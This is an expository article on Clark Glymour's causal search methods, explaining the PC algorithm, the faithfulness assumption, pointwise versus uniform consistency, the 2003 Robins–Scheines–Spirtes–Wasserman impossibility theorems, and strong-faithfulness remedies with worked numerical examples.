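# Clark Glymour, uniform consistency and the limits of causal inference

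## What does Glymour's causal search promise, and what is uniform consistency?

Clark Glymour (born 1942) is an American philosopher of science who founded the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Since the early 1980s he and his former students Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines have built computer procedures that infer causes from nonexperimental data, such as surveys and field measurements. They proved that under stated assumptions the procedures reach correct conclusions as the sample grows without bound. That result does not establish how large the sample must be, which is the subject of a theorem that Spirtes and Scheines published in 2003 with the epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

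### Causal search as estimation

In *An Academic Biography*, a memoir he wrote at Carnegie Mellon University's request, Glymour traces the project to papers by the sociologists Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner. They had shown, in a few simple examples, that one can use statistical patterns to distinguish between rival causal explanations. Glymour wondered whether a computer could find every such pattern in a data set and work out which explanations fit. He recruited Spirtes, Scheines and a third graduate student, Kevin Kelly, and in 1987 the four published *Discovering Causal Structure*. On his faculty page, Glymour calls the procedures of that period heuristic. They revised linear models that a researcher had already drawn up.

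Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines presented the theory in the next book, *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993, second edition 2000). They disputed the claim, taught in the statistics textbooks of the day, that only an experiment can establish a cause. The textbook argument was that a correlation between X and Y looks the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or some third thing causes both. They accepted this for two variables but asked where anyone had proved it for more than two. They proposed to treat the search for causes as ordinary statistical estimation. An estimator is a function that takes a sample and returns a mathematical object, usually a number. The object can also be a diagram of causes, and one can then ask, as statisticians do of any estimator, under which assumptions the search converges on the truth.

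Spirtes and colleagues promised less than critics sometimes supposed. In the preface, they call a procedure "asymptotically reliable" if it gives correct information whenever each statistical decision it relies on is true of the whole population. They add that the theorems show nothing about reliability in the short run, which they estimated by running the procedures on simulated data.

### The assumptions

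A causal graph is a diagram of variables, with arrows from direct causes to their effects and no cycles. An arrow from X to Y means that at least some changes to X, made without directly disturbing anything else, would change the probability of Y. In *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, Scheines uses a graph with one arrow from smoking to yellowed fingers and another from smoking to lung cancer. In this graph, bleaching the fingers would not change the probability of lung cancer.

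The causal Markov assumption ties the graph to the statistics. Given its direct causes, each variable is independent of every variable it does not affect. Among people who smoke the same amount, then, yellow fingers carry no further information about cancer. In symbols, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable V:

P(all variables) = ∏ P(V | direct causes of V)

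The assumption provably holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent. Certain quantum experiments appear to violate it. Spirtes and colleagues think this is no better reason to drop the assumption elsewhere than the falsity of classical mechanics is to stop using it to compute orbits.

The assumption applies only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables, even those missing from the data. A missing common cause of two variables is called an unmeasured confounder. An example would be the gene that the statistician Ronald Fisher thought might cause both smoking and lung cancer.

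Under the Markov assumption, the population has every independence that the causal graph implies, but it may also have others. The faithfulness assumption adds that every independence in the population follows from the graph, so none arises only because effects happen to cancel.

### The PC algorithm on three variables

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, removes and orients the edges of a graph by testing conditional independences. It assumes no unmeasured confounders. An example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, used in the 1993 book, shows how it works. The variables are whether a car's battery has charge, whether there is fuel in the tank, and whether the engine starts. Suppose that battery and fuel are independent, and that the other two pairs are dependent whether or not one holds the third variable fixed.

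1. Join every pair of variables by a line without an arrowhead.
2. Test each pair with nothing held fixed. Battery and fuel are independent, so delete the line between them, and record that nothing had to be held fixed to separate them.
3. Test the two remaining pairs with the third variable held fixed. Both stay dependent, so both lines stay.
4. The engine now sits between two variables with no line joining them, and it is not in the set recorded at step 2. Point both arrows at the engine.

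The last step draws a causal conclusion from a fact about independence. If the engine passed an influence from battery to fuel, or caused both, then battery and fuel would be dependent until we held the engine fixed. If two arrows meet at the engine instead, battery and fuel start out independent and become dependent once we know the state of the engine. For example, if the car will not start and the battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more likely.

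Scheines counts nine graphs that could have produced this pattern under the Markov assumption alone. Two of them must be cyclic, which leaves seven causal graphs in the sense used here. Adding the faithfulness assumption rules out all but one.

Other patterns are less informative. Suppose X and Z are dependent, but independent once we hold Y fixed. Three graphs fit: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, and X ← Y → Z. They imply different effects of an intervention, but no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them. PC therefore leaves both lines without arrowheads, which amounts to "no conclusion" about direction. Glymour (2009), in *Causation and Statistical Inference*, his chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Causation*, remarks that statisticians had tacitly required methods to succeed whatever the truth might be, without ever returning "don't know". By that standard, nobody could estimate causal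 effects without already knowing the graph.

The conclusions are even weaker if there may be unmeasured confounders. Scheines draws ten graphs that could then produce the battery pattern, and in some of them neither of the first two variables causes the third. The third variable doesn't cause either of the others in any of the ten, so an investigator can still rule that out. To learn that one variable does cause another, the investigator needs a fourth variable or outside knowledge, such as the order in time.

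In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, a later survey of their methods, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues state the guarantee for PC in the limit of a large sample of independent observations, given the assumptions above and consistent tests of independence. In a finite sample the tests make mistakes, and a test that wrongly deletes one line may lead the algorithm to orient arrows the wrong way elsewhere in the graph. The significance level of the individual tests also does not give an error rate for the finished graph.

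The algorithm can still do well on little data. The survey reanalyses 45 samples of Spartina, a marsh grass, from a North Carolina estuary, with 14 variables that might explain its growth. Multiple regression had picked out copper and potassium, which did not satisfy the biologists. PC connected growth directly only to acidity, at each of three significance levels. A greenhouse experiment partly supported this: growth varied with acidity at every level of salt, and with salt only at the middle level of acidity. The result is encouraging, but one success is not enough to estimate how often the algorithm errs.

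### Why exact cancellation seems negligible

Faithfulness fails when effects cancel. In an example that Scheines takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, smoking harms health directly but also leads people to exercise (an assumption he admits is absurd), which improves health. If the variables are scaled to have variance one, the correlation between smoking and health in a linear model is c + ab, where a is the effect of smoking on exercise, b is the effect of exercise on health, and c is the direct effect of smoking on health. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = −0.2, the correlation is exactly zero, although smoking directly harms health.

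The standard defence is that such coincidences have measure zero. The possible values of a, b and c fill a three-dimensional space, and those that satisfy c = −ab form a surface, which has no volume. Spirtes and colleagues prove this for linear models in general. If a probability distribution over the coefficients and variances gives probability zero to every set without volume, then the probability of a vanishing partial correlation that the graph does not force is zero. (A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables once others are held fixed statistically.) Glymour reports that the same holds for variables with a finite number of categories. Scheines adds an argument from scientific practice, which is that researchers distrust a theory that can explain a regularity only if its parameters happen to take particular values, and look for one that explains it by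 structure.

When the coincidence does occur, the search can reach a badly wrong conclusion. In 1951 the statistician Edward Simpson invented a table of 52 patients. Treatment goes with better survival among the men (8 of 13 treated survive, against 4 of 7 untreated) and among the women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). In the two groups together, exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated survive. Treatment and survival are therefore independent overall but dependent given sex, the same pattern as in the battery example. If these were the population frequencies, PC would conclude that treatment and survival are causes of the patient's sex. Background knowledge rules that out, but in an unfamiliar domain there may be none.

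Scheines reports a different objection from Robins. If three variables have a known time order and the first is independent of the third given the second, the Markov and faithfulness assumptions together imply that the second causes the third and that no unmeasured confounder links them. Robins thinks that epidemiological data always contain unmeasured confounders, so he would rather give up faithfulness than accept this conclusion. The measure-zero theorem does not cover degrees of belief like his, so it gives him no reason to change them.

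The defence also applies only to exact cancellation. If c changes from −0.2 to −0.21, the correlation becomes −0.01. Faithfulness then holds, and an infinite sample would reveal the dependence, but a real sample may not.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Roughly, a consistent estimator converges on the true value. Glymour distinguishes two precise versions of this idea, which differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Let a be the true value, â(N) the estimate from N observations, δ the error we will tolerate, and ε the risk we will accept of exceeding δ.

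An estimator â is pointwise consistent if, for all δ > 0, for all ε > 0, **for all a, there is an n** such that for all N > n, Pr(|â(N) − a| > δ) < ε.

An estimator â is uniformly consistent if, for all δ > 0 and ε > 0, **there is an n** such that, for all N > n and **for all a**, Pr(|â(N) − a| > δ) < ε.

Pointwise consistency allows the required sample size n to depend on the truth, because n is chosen after a. Uniform consistency requires a single n, chosen first, that keeps the chance of error low for every truth the assumptions allow. Both definitions also apply to procedures that search for graphs. Each has a weak form, in which the estimator may return no answer on some data but must eventually return one as the sample grows without bound. The proofs for PC and its relatives establish pointwise consistency.

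Glymour notes that only uniform consistency guarantees confidence intervals whose width shrinks to zero. A 95 percent confidence interval has to contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whatever that value is. If an estimator is uniformly consistent, then for ε = 0.05 and any δ there is a sample size n, the same for every a, beyond which the interval from â − δ to â + δ has the required coverage. A larger sample permits a smaller δ. With pointwise consistency alone, the n we need depends on a, which is unknown, and at any actual sample size there may be values of a for which the interval nearly always misses. The estimate eventually converges, but the investigator cannot tell whether the sample is large enough yet.

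### A margin on the correlation

The simplest decision that PC makes shows the difference. Are two normally distributed variables correlated or not? The usual test converts the sample correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 3). A test at the 5 percent level reports a correlation when z lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To catch a real correlation 80 percent of the time, its true z must lie about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations out. For a correlation of 0.1, z is 0.1003, so

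N ≈ 3 + (2.80 / 0.1003)² ≈ 780.

Stronger correlations are easier to detect (a correlation of 0.3 needs about 85 observations), so 780 observations are enough to detect any correlation of 0.1 or more, and we don't need to know its true value in advance. Each variable held fixed adds only one observation to the number needed. The 45 Spartina samples, if we treat them as independent, give the same power only for correlations above about 0.4.

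Consistency requires that we can make both error rates as low as we like, not just hold them at 5 and 20 percent. With enough data, we can do this if the true correlation is either zero or at least 0.1. For example, if we report a correlation only when r exceeds 0.05 in absolute value, about 3,100 observations bring both error rates below 1 percent, and more data would reduce them further.

Without the margin, no sample size is large enough for every nonzero correlation. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 78,500 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes nearly 8 million. With 780 observations, the test detects a correlation of 0.01 about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. A test whose cutoff shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows is still pointwise consistent, because it eventually detects any particular nonzero correlation. The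 difficulty comes from asking whether the correlation is exactly zero. Estimating its size is uniformly consistent without a margin, because the sampling error is at most about 1/√N whatever the true correlation is.

For many purposes the margin matters little, since an investigator may not care about a correlation of 0.01. But causal search aims to learn about effects, and its users would more naturally define the margin by the size of the effect, because they want to find any effect big enough to matter and are content to miss the rest. In the smoking example the direct effect was −0.2 even though the correlation was zero. If we rule out every nonzero causal effect smaller than some fixed size, does one sample size then protect us against error about the effects that remain?

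## What did Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman prove?

No sample size gives that protection if the data may lack a common cause, or if the investigator does not know the variables' order in time. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved this in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, under the same assumptions that make Glymour's search methods pointwise consistent. The proof assumes nothing about the form of the procedure, so it applies to any method of drawing causal conclusions from such data, not just PC and its relatives.

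### An effect that a confounder hides

In the paper's first example, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for the common causes of the two, which nobody has measured. All three are normally distributed with variance one, and

X = aZ + noise

Y = bX + cZ + noise

so that cov(X, Y) = b + ac. The effect of smoking on disease is b, and the confounder contributes ac.

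Let a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8. Z might be a trait that inclines people to smoke and also protects them from disease. An extra standard deviation of smoking raises the disease measure by 0.72 standard deviations, but the association through Z is ac = −0.72, so smoking and disease are uncorrelated. A search procedure applied only to data on X and Y would give the result that smoking does not cause disease. Faithfulness excludes this case because the independence comes from a cancellation.

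It excludes only the exact value, however. If we change c slightly and apply the earlier formula for the number of observations that a 5 percent test needs to detect a correlation 80 percent of the time, we get:

| c | Correlation of X and Y | Observations needed | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.09 | about 970 | 0.72 |
| −0.79 | 0.009 | about 97,000 | 0.72 |
| −0.799 | 0.0009 | about 9.7 million | 0.72 |
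| −0.8 | 0 | no number is enough | 0.72 |

The first three rows satisfy faithfulness. With c = −0.79 and 780 observations, the test finds no correlation about 94 percent of the time, and the procedure then reports that a large effect is absent. If Z were in the data, we could hold it fixed, and the partial correlation between smoking and disease would be 0.32. About 77 observations would be enough to detect it.

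At ordinary sample sizes, the values of c that make the correlation too weak to detect reliably are not especially rare. With 1,000 observations, they include everything between −0.90 and −0.70. With a million, the range shrinks to between −0.803 and −0.797, and it keeps shrinking as the sample grows but never disappears.

A confounder can also hide an effect of any size. An effect of 5 leaves a correlation of only 0.0005 if a = 0.99 and c = −5.05. This is hardly plausible, since Z would have to determine smoking almost completely, but the Markov and faithfulness assumptions do not rule it out.

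### Tests that may decline to answer

To turn the example into a theorem, we define a test as a function that takes a sample and returns 0 for "no effect", 1 for "an effect", or 2 for "no conclusion", an answer that search procedures like PC already allow.

A test that always returns the third value, 2, meaning no answer, never makes a mistake and so is uniformly consistent, as Zhang and Spirtes (2012) point out in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. Robins and colleagues therefore consider only nontrivial tests. A test is nontrivial if, for at least one distribution, its probability of returning 0 or its probability of returning 1 tends to one as the sample grows. This is a weak requirement, since the test may return 2 on every other distribution.

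Write θ for the causal effect. When X takes the values 0 and 1, θ is the average of Y if we set X to 1 for everyone, minus the average if we set X to 0 for everyone. A test of "θ = 0" is uniformly consistent if

1. the highest probability of answering 1, among all distributions with θ = 0, tends to zero; and
2. for every δ > 0, the highest probability of answering 0, among all distributions with |θ| ≥ δ, tends to zero.

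The δ in the second condition is the margin on the size of the effect. The theorem holds even though the definition allows a test to miss small effects.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns three variables that occur in the order Z, X, Y. X and Y are binary, and Z has finitely many values. If Z is unobserved, pointwise consistent tests of whether X affects Y exist under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, but no uniformly consistent test does. Without faithfulness, even a pointwise consistent test is impossible, because a cancellation could always explain the independence of X and Y.

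A simple rule achieves pointwise consistency. It compares the frequency of disease among smokers and nonsmokers and returns "no effect" if the difference is smaller than √(log n / n), where n is the number of observations, and "no conclusion" otherwise. The cutoff is about 0.09 for 780 observations and about 0.004 for a million, so the rule detects any particular dependence once the sample is large enough.

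To see why no rule can do better, suppose some nontrivial test were uniformly consistent. It would have to settle on a definite answer for at least one distribution. Whatever that answer is, it would be wrong for some other distribution that produces the same or nearly the same data.

- **The test settles on "an effect".** Confounding alone can produce any table of smoking and disease. Let Z have four values, one for each combination of X and Y, and let it determine both. X then has no effect on Y, but the test sees the same data and gives the same answer.
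- **X and Y are dependent and the test settles on "no effect".** Let Z have nothing to do with either variable, and let X cause Y strongly enough to produce the whole dependence. The data are again the same.
- **X and Y are independent and the test settles on "no effect".** Faithfulness makes this answer correct if the independence is exact, so here the proof needs a near-cancellation.

The paper shows how to construct the last case without relying on linear equations. For example, suppose half the population smokes, and half of the smokers and half of the nonsmokers fall ill. Suppose also that 55 percent of smokers and 95 percent of nonsmokers are susceptible to the illness, and that nobody else falls ill. Among the susceptible, 91 percent of smokers and 53 percent of nonsmokers fall ill, which gives an illness rate of 50 percent in both groups (0.55 × 0.91 and 0.95 × 0.53). Three quarters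 of the population are susceptible, so about 68 percent would fall ill if everyone smoked and about 39 percent if nobody did. Smoking therefore has an effect of 29 percentage points, even though smokers and nonsmokers fall ill at the same rate.

This distribution is unfaithful, but faithful ones lie arbitrarily close to it. If we change the percentages slightly, the cancellation is no longer exact, but the effect is still close to 29 points and the table of X and Y hardly changes. For any sample size n, we can make the change so small that the test's probability of returning "no effect" moves by less than, say, one in a thousand. Since that probability tends to one as n grows when there is no effect, for large n it is also close to one for the altered distribution, where the effect is large.

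We can repeat this for every n, with smaller changes as n grows, so the test's worst-case probability of error tends to one. But for any fixed distribution, the sample eventually becomes large enough to reveal the dependence, so the test is still pointwise consistent.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2016), in *Discovering Causal Structure from Observations*, points out that human judgement does not get round the theorem either.

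### Concluding that a cause is present

The smoking example leads to a false report that a cause is absent. Theorem 2 covers procedures that report a cause.

Three variables A, B and C occur in that time order. An unmeasured variable R may affect both B and C, and another, S, may affect both A and C. If every pair of A, B and C is dependent, but A and C become independent once we hold B fixed, then under faithfulness B must cause C. If S affected both A and C, they would stay dependent with B held fixed. If R affected both B and C, holding B fixed would make A informative about R, and so about C, just as the state of a car's battery becomes informative about its fuel once we know that the car won't start. This rules out both sources of confounding, so only an effect of B on C can explain why B and C are dependent.

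Those two sources can also nearly cancel each other. In a linear model with standardised variables, let A affect B by 0.5, let R affect both B and C by 0.6, and let S affect A by 0.4 and C by 0.6. B has no effect on C. The correlations are 0.5 for A and B, 0.48 for B and C, and 0.24 for A and C. Because 0.24 = 0.5 × 0.48, the partial correlation of A and C given B is exactly zero, and the search returns an effect of B on C of 0.48.

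If S affects A by 0.41 instead, the model is faithful and the partial correlation is about 0.006. An investigator would need about 223,000 observations to detect it. With far fewer, the investigator would probably report, with confidence, a substantial effect that does not exist.

Theorem 2 generalises this. When R and S are unmeasured, there are pointwise consistent tests of the effect of B on C but no uniformly consistent ones. Robins and colleagues note that here, unlike in the setting of Theorem 1, a pointwise consistent test can check whether the effect has a particular nonzero size. No test can do that in the smoking example, because any dependence between smoking and disease is compatible with any effect.

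### Confidence intervals

Theorem 4 shows that, in both of the settings above, no confidence procedure for the effect is both valid and consistent. A procedure is valid if its intervals contain the true effect at the stated rate whatever the distribution. It is consistent if, for at least one distribution, the intervals eventually exclude every false value. So an investigator who cannot control the error of a yes-or-no test cannot avoid the problem by reporting a range of effects instead.

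The proof is short. If such intervals existed, a researcher could conclude "an effect" when the interval excludes zero and "no effect" otherwise, letting the confidence level rise slowly towards 100 percent as the sample grows. This would be a uniformly consistent test, which Theorem 1 rules out.

In the smoking example, a correlation near zero is compatible with an effect of 0, 0.72 or 5. An interval that narrowed around zero would miss the other two. The interval from minus infinity to infinity is valid but uninformative. The paper's Theorem 3 gives the same result for single-number estimates. Pointwise consistent estimators exist if they are sometimes allowed to return no estimate, but uniformly consistent ones do not.

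### Unknown time order

Theorem 5 assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. Its example has four variables, all measured, but the investigator does not know their order. In one graph, X₁ and X₂ each cause X₃, which causes X₄. In the other, X₁ and X₂ each cause both X₃ and X₄, and X₄ causes X₃. The quantity to be estimated is the effect of X₃ on X₄, which is zero in the second graph because changing an effect does not change its cause.

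Under faithfulness, we can tell the two graphs apart because only the first implies that X₁ and X₂ are independent of X₄ given X₃. But suppose that in the first graph X₁ and X₂ each affect X₃ by 0.5, and X₃ affects X₄ by 0.6. The second graph gives the same correlations if X₁ and X₂ each affect X₄ by 0.3 and X₃ by 0.39, and X₄ affects X₃ by 0.37. Raising the two coefficients of 0.3 to 0.31 makes the second graph faithful, but the partial correlations that distinguish it from the first are still below 0.01. With a few thousand observations, a search would usually choose the first graph and report that X₃ affects X₄ by about 0.6, when the true effect is zero. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, call such models "close to unfaithful".

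So there is no uniformly consistent test of whether the effect equals a given nonzero value, nor any uniformly consistent estimate or consistent confidence interval. The theorem does not cover the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero. To explain why zero is special, Robins and colleagues consider two variables with no confounder. If the variables are correlated, either could be the cause of the other, but if they are uncorrelated, neither affects the other, whatever their order.

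### Measuring more variables

Measuring extra variables can make a pointwise consistent test possible. An investigator with data on X₃ and X₄ alone cannot determine how much one affects the other. If X₁ and X₂ are also measured, a pointwise consistent test exists, even allowing for unmeasured common causes. This raises the question of whether measuring enough variables would also make uniform consistency possible.

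Theorem 6 covers linear models with normally distributed variables. It shows that if there may be unmeasured variables and the investigator has not ruled out any causal graph, no nontrivial test of one variable's effect on another is uniformly consistent. This is true however many other variables are measured.

The proof adds one unmeasured common cause of the two variables. Suppose the measured data fit a direct effect of 0.3, and we want a model in which the effect is z. We set the arrow to z and choose the strengths of the common cause's effects on the two variables, x and y, so that z + xy is as close to 0.3 as we please. The sum z + xy replaces 0.3 everywhere it appeared, so all the other correlations also stay almost the same. A further small adjustment makes the distribution faithful. So for every faithful distribution and every z, there is another faithful distribution in which the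 effect is z and the measured variables are distributed almost identically.

The authors expected the result to extend beyond linear normal models but did not pursue a more general proof.

### Where uniform guarantees exist

The theorems do not contradict the 1993 book, whose results guaranteed only convergence in the limit. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, report that pointwise consistency is still often the only statistical guarantee that causal search algorithms have. They also point out that it is easy to obtain, because any procedure, however poor, can be made pointwise consistent by running a pointwise consistent algorithm alongside it and returning whichever graph scores better on a consistent measure of fit.

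Uniformly consistent tests do exist for associations, given a margin like the earlier one on the correlation. Robins and colleagues prove this for the difference in disease rates between smokers and nonsmokers. Uniform consistency therefore fails at the step from association to cause.

A randomised experiment makes that step safe. If a coin toss decides who smokes, Z no longer affects X. In the linear example, a becomes zero and the covariance b + ac reduces to b. The causal effect then equals an association, for which uniform tests exist.

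Observational data can also be enough if the investigator knows the time order and has measured every confounder, and if the confounders take only a few values. One can then compare smokers with nonsmokers separately at each value of Z and average the differences, without assuming faithfulness.

The restriction to a few values matters because, if Z is continuous, no two people share exactly the same value, and the investigator has to assume that people with similar values are comparable. Robins and colleagues report that without an assumption of this kind there is no uniformly consistent test, even if the investigator has measured everything that precedes X and Y.

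In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), the statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters later found a more serious problem with testing whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z. If a test keeps its false alarm rate below 5 percent for every distribution with a density, it detects any dependence at most 5 percent of the time, at any sample size. This problem disappears when Z has only two values, because one can test at each value and combine the results.

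A weaker requirement is that a test control false alarms only in the limit, separately for each distribution. Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that every such test still detects some dependences hardly more often than it raises false alarms, even with unlimited data. She also constructed a test that detects every dependence more often than it raises false alarms, and that eventually detects all those above a chosen strength.

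Her result bears on the pointwise guarantee for PC, which assumes a consistent test of conditional independence. Such tests exist for normal variables and for variables with finitely many categories, but not for continuous variables in general.

### Stepwise regression and model selection

Many researchers who have never used a causal search program rely on methods with the same defect. Robins and colleagues name stepwise regression, Bayesian model selection and the common scoring criteria. These methods compare models that leave out different variables, and leaving out a variable amounts to deleting an arrow from the graph. Robins and colleagues extend the conclusion to any technique that uses the data to eliminate variables with small effects.

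The smoking example shows how such a method can go wrong even when Z is in the data. Suppose c = −0.79 and there are 100 people. Forward stepwise regression adds variables one at a time, starting with the one that best predicts the outcome by itself. Smoking's correlation with disease is 0.009 and Z's is −0.14, so the procedure would usually stop without including either. An ordinary regression that included both from the start would detect the effect of smoking about 90 percent of the time.

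## Can a stronger faithfulness assumption restore the guarantee?

The impossibility proofs rely on models that are faithful but arbitrarily close to unfaithful. The obvious remedy is to assume that such models do not occur. Zhang and Spirtes proposed this at a conference in 2003, the year the theorems appeared. The assumption restores uniform consistency, but it is harder to judge whether anyone should believe it.

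### A threshold on every partial correlation

Fix a number λ between 0 and 1. A normal distribution is λ-strongly faithful to a causal graph if, for every pair of variables X and Y and every set C of other variables,

the graph does not force X and Y to be independent given C ⟺ |ρ(X, Y | C)| > λ,

where ρ is the partial correlation. If λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness. If λ is positive, every partial correlation is either exactly zero or larger than λ, which is the kind of margin that makes a test of a single correlation uniformly consistent.

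The result for one correlation extends easily to a whole graph, because a set of variables has finitely many partial correlations and each graph implies which of them are zero. Zhang and Spirtes test every partial correlation and accept a graph only if all the results match what it implies. They also accept any other graphs that imply the same zeros. The chance of a mistake is at most the sum of the chances of error in the individual tests, each of which has a uniform bound.

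Ten variables, for example, have 11,520 partial correlations. Suppose λ = 0.05 and a partial correlation counts as zero if its estimate is below 0.025. With about 34,000 observations, the chance of misclassifying even one partial correlation is below 5 percent for every model the assumption allows. Four variables have only 24 partial correlations and need about 15,000 observations. PC relies on the same kind of test, so it needs no modification.

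The proof does not use the premise that the data include every common cause, so Zhang and Spirtes conclude that FCI, a relative of PC that allows for unmeasured confounders, is also uniformly consistent. In the smoking example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.72, a λ of 0.05 rules out every c between about −0.86 and −0.74, so the confounder can no longer cancel the effect. This does not make FCI more informative, because the right answer is still "no conclusion" if smoking and disease are correlated.

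### What λ = 0.05 rules out

The assumption excludes much more than near-cancellation. Suppose again that all variables have variance one.

- **Weak effects.** If X is the only direct cause of Y, its effect must exceed 0.05.
- **Long chains.** The correlation between the ends of a chain is the product of the effects along it. Three effects of 0.35 in a row give 0.043, so the assumption forbids this chain although none of its links is especially weak.
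- **Many small causes.** The squared correlations between an outcome and its independent causes cannot add up to more than one. If each correlation exceeds 0.05, there must be fewer than 400 causes. A trait that depends slightly on each of several thousand independent genes would violate the assumption.

In the example where smoking harms health directly but leads people to exercise, the assumption also excludes any direct effect between −0.25 and −0.15. An investigator who wants to estimate that effect has to rule out those values before seeing any data.

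Zhang and Spirtes also considered a condition that permits weak effects but requires every partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect of one on the other, so that a small correlation implies a small effect. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something similar when they drop insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the rest causally. If there are no unmeasured confounders, this condition also allows uniformly consistent tests, but the tests must sometimes return no answer. In the four-variable example with unknown time order, if X₁ and X₂ barely affect X₃, the correlations that distinguish the two graphs are all tiny, so a test that always returned a graph would often return the wrong one.

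### Sparse graphs with many variables

In 2007 the statisticians Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann let λ shrink as the sample grows instead of keeping it fixed. As Spirtes and Zhang summarise the result, PC remains uniformly consistent for linear models with normal variables even if the number of variables grows as fast as any fixed power of the sample size. The graph must be sparse, meaning that no variable has too many neighbours, and λ must not shrink too fast.

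Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, give the required threshold as roughly √(d log p / n), where n is the number of observations, p the number of variables and d the largest number of neighbours. Because p enters only through its logarithm, going from 100 variables to 10,000 raises the threshold by a factor of only 1.4. The threshold rises faster with the number of neighbours, because PC has to hold sets of them fixed. With 1,000 observations, 1,000 variables and at most four neighbours each, the threshold is 0.17, up to a constant factor, and every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero would have to be larger than that.

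### How much of the space is close to a cancellation?

Zhang and Spirtes offered a partial defence of strong faithfulness. For any graph and any smooth prior over its coefficients, a small enough λ makes the excluded models as improbable as one likes. Uhler and colleagues later investigated how small λ would have to be.

Their simplest case has the same graph as the exercise example. X₁ affects X₂ by a, X₂ affects X₃ by b, and X₁ affects X₃ directly by c. Each variable also has independent noise of variance one, and a, b and c can each take any value from −1 to 1, so the possible models fill a cube. The graph forces no independences, and the distribution is unfaithful if any of six expressions is zero:

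a, b, c, c + ab, b(1 + a²) + ac, bc − a.

Setting each expression to zero gives a surface in the cube. Three of these surfaces are flat and three are curved. They have no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes every model close to a surface. The excluded models around each surface form a slab, whose volume is roughly the surface's area times the slab's thickness. With λ = 0.05, the slabs around the three flat surfaces alone fill at least 14 percent of the cube.

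Larger graphs have many more surfaces, up to one for each partial correlation. Their equations also multiply more coefficients together, so the surfaces can bend more and have more area inside the cube. For certain shapes of graph, Uhler and colleagues derive a minimum for the share of models that violate strong faithfulness. With ten variables, their formulas give:

| Shape of the graph | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
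|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: only one path between any two variables | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Ring: the edges form a single loop | 91% | 37% | 4% |
| Fan: one variable affects eight others, which all affect the tenth | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

They also simulated random graphs of three, five and ten variables, 10,000 at each density. The share of violations rose with the number of variables and the density. For sparse ten-variable graphs, in which each variable had two neighbours on average, the share was nearly 100 percent at λ = 0.1, about 90 percent at 0.01 and about 70 percent at 0.001. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes nearly 8 million observations, so most of these small models contain some dependence that even a sample of that size could easily miss.

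A model violates the assumption if even one of its thousands of partial correlations is too small, and PC may never test that one. Uhler and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations using only pairs of neighbours and small sets of variables held fixed. This narrower condition is close to the least that PC needs, but the share of violations fell only slightly. These percentages measure only how often the guarantee fails to apply. A violation need not ruin the whole graph, since a single missed dependence may lead to only one or two wrong edges.

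Uhler and colleagues tested whether violations of strong faithfulness come from weak effects, which matter little, by excluding all coefficients below 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This helped a lot in trees, because a single path leaves nothing to cancel. It made hardly any difference in fans, because strong effects along different paths can cancel just as well as weak ones.

These results also limit the guarantee in Kalisch and Bühlmann's theorem. Even for trees, the share of violations tends to zero only if the number of variables grows more slowly than √(n / log n), and for fans only if it grows more slowly than log n. The theorem allows far more variables than observations, but with that many variables and uniformly distributed coefficients, its main assumption is almost certainly false.

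Uniform sampling assumes that effects in nature are independent of each other, that strong effects are as common as weak ones, and that positive effects are as common as negative ones. Because all the surfaces pass through the point where every coefficient is zero, a distribution with more weak effects, such as a normal one, would produce more violations. One concentrated near −1 and 1 would produce fewer. Near-cancellation could be much more common than in these simulations if real effects are adjusted to offset each other, as in a body that regulates its temperature. The simulations show that the measure-zero argument gives no reason to expect violations to be rare, but they do not estimate how often real systems violate strong faithfulness.

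### Failures that the data can reveal

Another response is to assume less than faithfulness and use data to check for violations of it. Faithfulness cannot be tested directly because it relates the data to an unknown graph. However, it implies that some graph accounts exactly for the independences in the population, and data can refute that implication. In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes use this to distinguish detectable violations from undetectable ones.

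One example comes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and whether he presses at all affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite does not affect the explosion. Bite and explosion are therefore independent, whether or not the choice of hand is held fixed. No graph of the three variables implies both independences while leaving the other two pairs dependent, so the violation of faithfulness is detectable.

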